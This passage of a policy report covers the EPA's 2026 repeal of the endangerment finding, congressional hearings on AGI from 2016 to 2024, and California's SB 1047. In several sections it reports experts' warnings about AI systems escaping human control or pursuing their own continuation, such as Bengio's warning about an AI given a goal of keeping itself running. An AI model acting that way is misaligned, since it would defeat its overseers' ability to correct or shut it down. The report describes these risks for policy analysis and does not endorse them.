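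(Bommasani and colleagues write that Exxon modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". The figures are the share of projections that proved consistent with observations. They don't say how close each one came.)

In public, Exxon expressed much more doubt. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on "sheer speculation". The tobacco files show a similar contradiction between private knowledge and public claims. But Exxon did not hide its research as cigarette makers had, and its scientists published many of their results in journals. ExxonMobil says that people who accuse it of having known are wrong. The company also won a 2019 trial in which New York's attorney general accused it of misleading investors about the costs of climate rules. The judge said his decision was not about whether the company had contributed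 to climate change, and he made no findings like Kessler's about its public statements on climate science.

### The endangerment finding

The most direct legal test of scientific doubt has been at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This is a fairly low standard of evidence, since the agency needs only reasonable grounds to anticipate harm.

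In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, partly because it thought the science was too uncertain. The Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the EPA could rely on scientific uncertainty only if it was so profound that the agency could not reach a reasoned judgment.

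The EPA published its endangerment finding on 15 December 2009. It concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that emissions from motor vehicles contribute to the danger. It estimated that American vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The agency relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies, and industry groups objected that it had delegated its judgment to those bodies. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that objection, saying that the EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it dealt with a scientific question. A consensus body's conclusions could therefore support a regulation in court, a test that testimony in Congress did not have to meet.

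### The Energy Department's report and the repeal

The finding remained in force through the first Trump administration. In 2025, during the second, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science to write a critical review. They were Christy and Curry from the 2017 hearing, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Their report, published in July, argued that official assessments overstate the dangers of climate change.

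The EPA published its proposal to withdraw the endangerment finding on 1 August 2025. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the agency argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that emissions from American vehicles were too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them was costly and futile. It also argued that the science was too uncertain to support the finding, relying on the five scientists' report.

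The EPA received more than 570,000 comments, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. A group of 85 climate scientists led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University called the report "not scientifically credible", and 114 public health researchers filed a separate rebuttal. In Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, the epidemiologist Kristie Ebi objected that the report correctly cited her work showing that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide, but left out her results on nutrition. In those experiments, wheat and rice grown at double the carbon dioxide lost about 10% of their protein and 30% of their B vitamins. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, the country's main scientific advisory body, reported that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific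 dispute.

Two environmental groups also sued over how Wright had set up the panel. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires outside groups that advise federal agencies to have a fairly balanced membership, hold open meetings and keep open records. Congressional witness lists don't have to be balanced. On 30 January 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts declared that the panel had violated the act on all three points. The judge did not rule on whether the panel's science was right.

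On 18 February 2026 the EPA published its final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, which withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles back to the 2012 model year. The agency concluded that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate in response to global climate change. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Finally, it argued that the standards were futile, because even eliminating greenhouse gas emissions from all US vehicles would affect temperature and sea level by an amount within the margin of error for measuring them.

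The EPA's final rule did not adopt the agency's earlier argument that the science was too uncertain. According to the rule, the Administrator still had "concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding but was not making a new finding. In a footnote that Inside Climate News quotes, the agency said that because of concerns commenters had raised, it was not relying on the five scientists' report "for any aspect of this final action".

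Dessler explained in an interview that the EPA "couldn't defend it in court". He may be right, since under *Massachusetts* the agency would have had to show profound uncertainty despite the findings of the National Academies. But the administration also had a reason to prefer the legal argument. Harvard EELP notes that if courts accept that the EPA lacks authority over greenhouse gases, a later administration can't restore the rules without a new law from Congress. If the repeal were based on scientific doubt, a later administration could reverse it after reviewing the evidence.

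The futility argument still depends on climate science, because estimating how little a policy would change the temperature requires a climate model. The EPA used modelling that commenters had submitted, along with its own analysis. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general and a separate set of environmental and health groups asked the agency to reconsider the rule because, they said, the public had no chance to comment on this modelling.

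### Where the court cases stand

The EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Seventeen health and environmental organisations had filed the first challenge on the day the rule appeared. Eighteen young people, an electric vehicle trade group and 24 states also petitioned the D.C. Circuit, which reviews such rules directly. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join the case on the EPA's side. In June, environmental and health groups also sued over the agency's procedure (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

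Much of the litigation so far has been about timing and records. In July, some of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could first answer the requests for reconsideration, according to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The agency opposed the pause in August. On 5 October the court refused the young people's request to keep the vehicle standards in force during the case, according to *Venner v. EPA*, a page by Our Children's Trust, which represents them. The judges said only that the request did not meet the strict test for such an order. They had yet to hear the main arguments, and the next step was to set a schedule for written briefs.

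Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) think the case will almost certainly reach the Supreme Court. Three of the four justices who dissented in 2007 are still on the Court, but none of the five in the majority is, according to the Georgetown law article *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*. The rest of today's conservative majority, all appointed by President Trump, joined a 2022 decision that used the major questions doctrine to limit the EPA's authority over power plant emissions.

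### Do scientific disputes cause delay?

The EPA dropped its argument about scientific uncertainty but still repealed the standards. This fits the argument that Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, made in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). He argued that people who disagree about values often argue as if they disagreed about facts. Nature is complex enough that each side can find genuine facts to support its position. Scientific disciplines also tend to line up with particular values. A geneticist may see a modified crop as a precise change to a plant, while an ecologist sees a new organism in a field full of other species. What politicians call uncertainty may therefore be a mismatch between two sound bodies of research, and further study can widen it. Sarewitz concluded that people have to settle the conflict of values politically before science can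 help much.

Pielke made a related argument in *The Honest Broker* (2007). People in a building who hear that a tornado is coming all want to survive, so information about its path is nearly enough to settle what they should do. People arguing about abortion have no such common goal, and no discovery in biology would settle their dispute. Pielke thinks people have too often treated climate politics like the tornado case. In *The Climate Fix* (2010), he proposed an "iron law" that governments choose economic growth when they have to choose between it and cutting emissions.

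Some of the best evidence for this view comes from July 1997, in the last year of the period McCright and Dunlap studied. The Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries to cut emissions without also binding developing ones. Senators could vote for it whatever they thought of Hansen's models, and those who accepted the science did. McCright and Dunlap argue that the conservative campaign against climate science was a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December. The vote suggests that ratification would have been very difficult even without the campaign.

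Doubt can delay action even if it isn't the only obstacle, and opponents of regulation thought so too. In 1998 a group working with the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". Around 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" a primary issue, because voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. Both documents were about strategy, so they are better evidence of what opponents wanted than of whether the strategy worked.

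Facts also affect what people with fixed values should choose. A senator who would accept higher fuel prices to prevent severe flooding, but not to prevent mild inconvenience, needs to know which to expect. In US surveys, people who think scientists disagree about global warming are less likely to support climate policy. In an experiment published in 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. Participants' estimates of the consensus rose sharply, but their support for action increased only slightly. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that the data did not show even that small effect.

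Organised doubt probably delayed climate policy in the United States, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Conflicts over cost and fairness would have slowed it anyway. Doubt also makes those conflicts harder to resolve in the way Sarewitz recommends, because a legislator who calls the science unsettled doesn't have to explain how much harm to accept in return for cheaper fuel.

In its 2026 rule, the EPA said that this choice belongs to Congress. Critics answer that Congress already made it in the Clean Air Act. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) adds that Congress never rejected the authority the agency claimed in 2009, and that later laws passed by Congress built on it.

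## AGI in United States hearings, 2016 to 2024

When Congress first took up AI in 2016, there was no body like the IPCC to assess expert opinion on it. The closest thing to an official account was a White House report published seven weeks before the first Senate hearing, in which federal officials judged that AGI was decades away and advised policymakers to give it little weight.

### The White House report of 2016

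The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on 12 October, after five public workshops and a request for information that drew 161 responses. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, described general AI as a "notional future AI system" at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between that and the narrow systems of the day, which each did one kind of job, such as translating text or playing a game. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". According to the covering letter, machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

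A footnote gave a much wider spread of opinion, from 2030 to centuries away, so the "consensus" included some people who expected AGI in 14 years. To explain why it discounted the optimists, the council cited Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade. It took 40 years. The council also warned against assuming that a machine that does one task well could soon do everything.

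*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 report by the National Science and Technology Council, advised that distant worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and funding research on longer-term ones.

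This argument doesn't depend on the timeline, since someone who expected AGI by 2030 could accept it if they agreed about what to do in 2016. Better security and more research are worth having even if fears about AGI are baseless, but licensing the most capable systems, or capping the computing power a company may use to train them, would then be much harder to justify. The council's reasoning works only as long as nobody is seriously proposing such rules, and in 2016 hardly anyone was. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been warning about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, was pleased. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the council had recommended research on long-term capabilities.

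In a later chapter the council suggested that the government watch for milestones on the way to general AI, such as success at broader and less structured tasks.

### The hearings of 2016 and 2018

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing on AI. His office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as Congress's first hearing devoted only to AI. The four witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016).

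Cruz's main concern was competition. He said the United States had to "remain a global leader" as China and other countries invested in AI, according to Route Fifty (2016). AGI came up when Cruz asked about Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Horvitz replied that there was a lot of hyperbole about such things. The Register (2016) reported that the senators also heard about Elon Musk's warnings, and that Moore stressed how limited existing systems were.

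Two witnesses disagreed openly about the timeline for AGI on 26 June 2018, at a joint hearing of two House Science Committee subcommittees. The committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018) lists understanding the difference between narrow and general intelligence as one purpose of the hearing. Before any witness had spoken, Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican in the chair, said that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems", according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She mentioned Musk's view that AI threatens civilisation, then said that her constituents worried more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

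Tim Persons, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for Congress, agreed with her, saying general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Brockman disagreed. He told the members that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. At the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, it would have grown about 12-fold. He expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware. He said it was an open question whether that would be enough for AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out".

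Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, asked the two men why they differed. Brockman said that much of the argument about AGI relied on emotion or intuition, while his own projections were based on measurements. Persons said that many people in the field were mildly sceptical. He said that imitating human intelligence was very hard, particularly when nobody had properly defined it. Lipinski then cut him off for lack of time and asked about jobs.

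The two positions were compatible, and the members might have found this with a few more minutes. Persons said that AGI was unlikely for decades, and Brockman said that nobody could rule out its arriving sooner. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028 could have agreed with both. Neither witness gave a probability, and no member asked for one. Brockman's evidence was also about the inputs to AI systems, and a 300,000-fold increase in computing power doesn't by itself show how much more capable they will become. He asked for little on the basis of this evidence, mainly recommending that the government start measuring progress so that it could plan from forecasts.

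### May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Within days, thousands of people, including several future witnesses, began signing an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law then held three hearings on AI in four months, led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican.

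Three witnesses testified at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI aims to build AGI, gave the senators no date for it. He proposed a new agency to license AI models above some threshold of ability, along with safety standards and independent audits. He suggested setting the threshold at abilities such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents, which would not require a definition of AGI.

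Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own worst fear, and Altman replied about jobs. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI companies, pointed out that Altman had still not told the committee his worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not mention extinction.

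Marcus thought AGI was not close and guessed it was 50 years away. He still wanted the strictest review of new systems, with a safety check before release modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines, because the systems already on sale worried him.

Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She preferred existing agencies to a new one and made no argument about AGI. Her proposed rules would not cover a general system that was dangerous before anyone had put it to a particular use.

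### Two panels in July 2023

On 18 July a House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on AI in war. A week earlier, in an online conversation, Musk had told its chairman, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, that AGI was five or six years away. The forecast appears in the hearing record, *Man and Machine* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024), only because Khanna repeated it and asked the three witnesses for their own estimates.

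Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, declined to predict when AGI would arrive. He called it "an ill-defined concept" and said that current systems struggled even with basic maths, a weakness that later models overcame. He said the idea should not much affect decisions about economic or military leadership, and that talk of timelines was often a way to "distract from the current conversation". Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, both called Musk's date "aspirational". Mahmoudian said the field was heading towards AGI, though "obviously, not in 5 years", and wanted investment in safety to keep pace with investment in research.

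Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* reported that all three experts expected AGI to take longer than Musk had predicted, but only two did. Wang objected to the question instead. None of the three offered evidence for a later date, and Khanna then asked about security clearances. Musk's forecast of five or six years runs to 2028 or 2029, so it is too early to judge it.

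Wang had an interest in turning the members' attention to the present, because the Pentagon was one of his customers and he had come to ask for more spending on military data and testing. That doesn't make him wrong, and he disclosed the connection in his opening statement. The members also put two essays into the record: Wang's own, on how to win "the AI war", and "Why AI Will Save the World", in which the investor Marc Andreessen dismisses fears that AI will kill everyone. They included no essay for the opposite view.

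Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, described Musk's argument that China and the United States are natural partners because China has as much to lose if AI takes control of government. Gallagher had already said he was not persuaded. Wang told Gaetz it would be "a stretch" to call China a teammate. Members who thought loss of control was a real possibility, rather than science fiction, would have had some reason to want talks with Beijing instead of seeing only a race.

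On 25 July, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses who took loss of control seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spent most of his time on a danger that did not require AGI. His company had worked with biosecurity experts to test what its models could tell someone trying to make a biological weapon. He said that in two or three years AI might supply the steps such a person could not find in books or online. He also described a range of longer-term problems. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the most extreme concern from his testimony, that a powerful enough AI "could be a threat to humanity as a whole".

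Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years to a few decades. The short end of that range worried him most because it would leave too little time to prepare. Wasil and Durgin also quote his warning that loss of control "could emerge in as little as a few years" if people gave an AI a goal that included keeping itself running. He said society "may only have a few chances" to get such a system right, so reacting after the event could be very costly.

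Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, treated AGI as the field's goal and estimated that achieving it would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He asked how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. He wanted a mandatory off-switch and an agency that could license systems and remove them from the market.

Bengio gave a wide range of dates and the House witnesses gave almost none, so the two panels disagreed less about timing than they seemed to. They differed over how to respond to a small or unknown chance that AGI would come early. Wang thought the uncertainty made AGI a poor guide to policy, while Bengio thought it was the reason to act quickly.

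### September 2023: "science fiction", half measures and open models

On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law that would have created an independent body to license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of high-risk applications such as facial recognition. Four days later they held a hearing, their third, to discuss it.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. He said that AI is a computer program limited by its training, inputs and outputs, and that people will always decide how much power to give it. This was the most direct denial of danger at any of these hearings, but it doesn't answer Bengio and Russell's worry that people might hand over power before they understood a system's goals. Dally also said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since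 anyone can copy published algorithms, and warned against rules that would push development abroad. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced models, so strict limits on training would have cost it sales.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave no date for AGI, but he supported licensing and wanted a "safety brake" on any AI that controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid. He compared it to the emergency brakes on lifts and trains. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said nothing about AGI. He called transparency, bias checks and ethics codes "half measures" and asked for firm limits on what companies may do. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails skip the question of whether a system should exist.

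A week after that hearing, on 19 September, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. He spoke mostly about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use, and argued that open release makes systems safer and helps the United States keep its lead. Meta was then the best-known American company doing this, so he was also defending his employer's strategy. He expressed his scepticism about catastrophe most bluntly in the press. In October he told the *Financial Times* that debating existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. That remark was not part of his testimony, though people in Washington could also read it.

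### The Senate working group's roadmap

Much of the Senate's questioning of experts in late 2023 took place in nine "AI Insight Forums" that were closed to the press and the public. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held them with three other senators, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. One forum was about "doomsday scenarios". No transcripts were published, only participants' written statements. After the first forum, participants such as Musk described the discussion to reporters outside.

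The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees. In a passage quoted by Wasil and Durgin, they wrote that there was "not widespread agreement" on what AGI means or the threshold for achieving it. They encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy "based on that analysis".

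This was close to the opposite of the White House position in 2016, when the council had said that near-term policies were almost the same whatever the answer. The senators implied that the right policy depended on the answer, so committees had to find it before they wrote any rules. That order is defensible if the question can be settled, but in the previous year's hearings alone, experts had given estimates of when AGI would arrive that ranged from a few years to half a century, and they disagreed about how to narrow the range. The roadmap set no deadline and could not bind the committees, so a chair who preferred to do nothing could go on "characterising" AGI for as long as the experts disagreed.

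Other members tried to avoid the problem by naming specific harms. In the spring of 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme risks, also excerpted by Wasil and Durgin, that concentrates on AI that could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A lawmaker can test a model for that without deciding whether it counts as AGI, an advantage shared by Altman's proposal to license by ability. But the framework covers much less about a system escaping control, the danger that most depends on AGI.

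Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, treated expert disagreement as a reason to take the risk seriously. He told a journalist that while thoughtful people such as Geoffrey Hinton worried about the end of humanity, Congress could not ignore it, even if the chance was one in a thousand: "We see it with hurricanes and storms all the time." Small chances of huge losses do justify some precaution, but his argument doesn't establish how much, and it would apply equally to any disaster that a few respected scientists took seriously. His remark did not commit him to a particular bill.

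In December 2024 the House's bipartisan task force on AI recommended an incremental approach, with existing agencies regulating AI in their own sectors.

### Helen Toner on the gap between companies and Congress

The Judiciary subcommittee held its last AI hearing of that Congress on 17 September 2024. The witnesses were Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the senators that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He warned that the results could be catastrophic, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*.

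Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, described a gap between what people in the leading companies believed about AGI and what people in Washington thought they believed. She said policy circles saw AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while the companies' scientists and engineers took it seriously as a goal. Many of them thought it achievable in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three.

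Toner offered the billions of dollars and thousands of talented people going into building AGI as evidence that the companies were serious about it. She said they were investing because top researchers saw a decade of steady progress with room to continue. The investment is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the researchers are right, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it. Her account of opinion inside the companies came from her own contacts. To show that company leaders also saw great danger, she quoted remarks they had made in interviews and elsewhere in a footnote, which made them part of the record. In one, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

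Like Wang, Toner thought the argument over definitions was a distraction, but she drew the opposite conclusion. For making policy now, she wrote, "nailing down the perfect definition is not what matters". To her, the important fact was that companies were building machines to do a growing share of human work and seemed to be succeeding.

She was unusually direct about expert disagreement. She wrote that experts "disagree wildly on what to expect in the future" and that no neutral method exists to decide between them. Companies cited the immature science as a reason not to regulate yet, while continuing to release more capable systems based on that same science. She therefore called a "wait and see" policy "totally inadequate". She did not claim to know how long Congress had or how hard it would be to control an AI smarter than people.

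Toner then used a form of the argument that the White House had made in 2016. She recommended disclosure of safety tests and incidents, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability and money for the science of measuring AI. These measures would help with both the dangers of advanced AI and problems people already had. The council had reasoned that if the same policies are right either way, AGI can wait, while Toner reasoned that nobody needs to settle the AGI question before adopting them.

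Most of Toner's list was process regulation, meaning rules that require disclosure, testing or record-keeping without limiting what a company may build. The argument is strongest for such rules because they cost less if the fears turn out to be wrong. It would not support a ban or a cap on training. Toner addressed this limit by asking Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly as AI advanced.

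### Did senators drop the witnesses' qualifications?

The most thorough study of these hearings so far is critical of both the witnesses and the senators. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded statements for shared ideas about AI that rested on a belief in technological progress or on an industry's account of the public interest.

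She found three ideas: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and, in what she calls "AI nationalism", that American companies building AI are advancing the country's values and interests. In her account, industry witnesses put these ideas forward, senators took them up, and present harms such as scams, discrimination and pollution dropped out of the discussion.

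According to the abstract, the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and the text puts industry at ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them labelled only as industry. Three more have a mixed label: Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher. Toner and Saunders are listed as former industry. The industry share is therefore 38% for the first eight alone, 52% with the mixed labels included, and 62% with the former industry witnesses as well. All five of the added witnesses came to criticise the companies or to ask for stricter rules. The list better supports a narrower complaint, that it includes no trade union, no civil rights group and nobody who testified as a person harmed by AI.

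Leach also argues that senators repeated the industry's claims without the witnesses' qualifications. In May 2023 Altman said that AI might "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable" of it. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer and technology to "help stop climate change" among AI's "enormously productive uses", which clearly supports Leach's argument. Her other example is weaker because Dick Durbin, the committee's chairman, kept the qualification. He spoke of "the positive potential of AI" and said that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments.

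The senators and companies Leach quotes shared some ideas, but her quotations don't show that the senators learned them from the companies. She pairs Dally's remark that the genie is out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", but Booker said it in May 2023, four months before Dally testified. She illustrates AI nationalism with Senator Chris Coons, who spoke at the first hearing, and Rijul Gupta, a company head who spoke at the fifth. Members of Congress had been talking about a race with China since Cruz's hearing in 2016, and in 2018 the House Science Committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, warned about Chinese spending on AI before any witness had spoken.

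Leach is right that Blumenthal dismissed a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said in July 2023, comparing AI to a gold rush. Leach also says that neither he nor Altman would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman had proposed licensing in May, and Blumenthal's own framework would have denied a licence to developers who could not meet its conditions. A licence limits what a company may build, though one can argue that the framework was too weak, or that large companies like licensing because it keeps out smaller rivals.

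Leach cites Russell's figure of $14 quadrillion as an example of inflated claims about benefits and notes that Russell did not explain it at the hearing. Russell had published the reasoning in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). If AI raised living standards everywhere to those of a rich country, world income would rise about tenfold, and the present value of that gain comes to about $13.5 quadrillion. The estimate depends on the assumption that AI can do nearly everything people do. But Russell used the figure to explain why companies would be so hard to stop. He called the sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward" and went on to warn about losing control.

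Leach looked for ideas that serve the industry, and she doesn't list the danger of superhuman AI among the shared understandings, although two of the six hearings were largely about it. In those hearings, too, senators simplified what witnesses said. Bengio estimated that human-level AI was a few years to a few decades away. Blumenthal kept only the early end of that range when he said in the same hearing that superhuman AI might be just "a couple of years away".

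## Frontier AI bills in California and New York, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Prominent computer scientists and AI companies were divided over the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, and New York adopted a similar one, the RAISE Act.

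### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models that developers made by spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) a covered model. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), committee staff estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. The bill was therefore aimed at models that nobody was yet known to have built.

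Developers had to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is close to the loss of control that Bengio and Russell had described to the Senate. The definition did not mention AGI. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it included a test of marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

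Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release it had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

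Most of these duties were process regulation, but one rule barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. No official had to approve a release in advance, so the developer judged the risk first, and a court might review that judgment later.

### The committee stage

In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, staff responded to the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had dismissed the bill's concerns as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". They wrote that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said otherwise. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill, along with the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction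 from AI, which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had also signed. The signatures show that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but they do not show that those people were right.

Wiener himself made a more modest case, telling the committee that existing models did not yet have hazardous abilities but showed warning signs, and that companies should therefore test larger ones before releasing them.

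The Assembly committee's staff wrote that models above the bill's computing threshold "may end up being completely harmless" and that models below it might one day be dangerous. Their answer was to let a state regulator change the threshold from 2027, so that the bill could go ahead without first settling which models would be dangerous. The $100 million minimum would stay fixed unless the legislature changed it.

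At the hearing on 18 June, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said that many opponents thought the bill premature and asked, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?" Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, where lawmakers had waited until the harm was done, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Those examples show that waiting can be harmful, but they provide little evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

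Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, told the committee that safety testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. If a precaution is that cheap, even a small chance of mass casualties could justify it. But his figures did not include audits or lawsuits, and opponents worried most about lawsuits. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to arbitrary thresholds, the shutdown rule and liability for what other people did with a model. These were all objections to the remedy, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, observed that the definition of critical harm had not been at issue.

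### The letters of August 2024

On 7 August Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor and legislative leaders. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they conceded that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain" but called the risks probable and serious enough to require testing. They wrote that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They did not need to claim that AGI was near to make this argument.

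They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company would have to pay for audits and protocols even if its models were harmless. Their prediction that the case for the bill would become more evident within a year has held up better. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model would.

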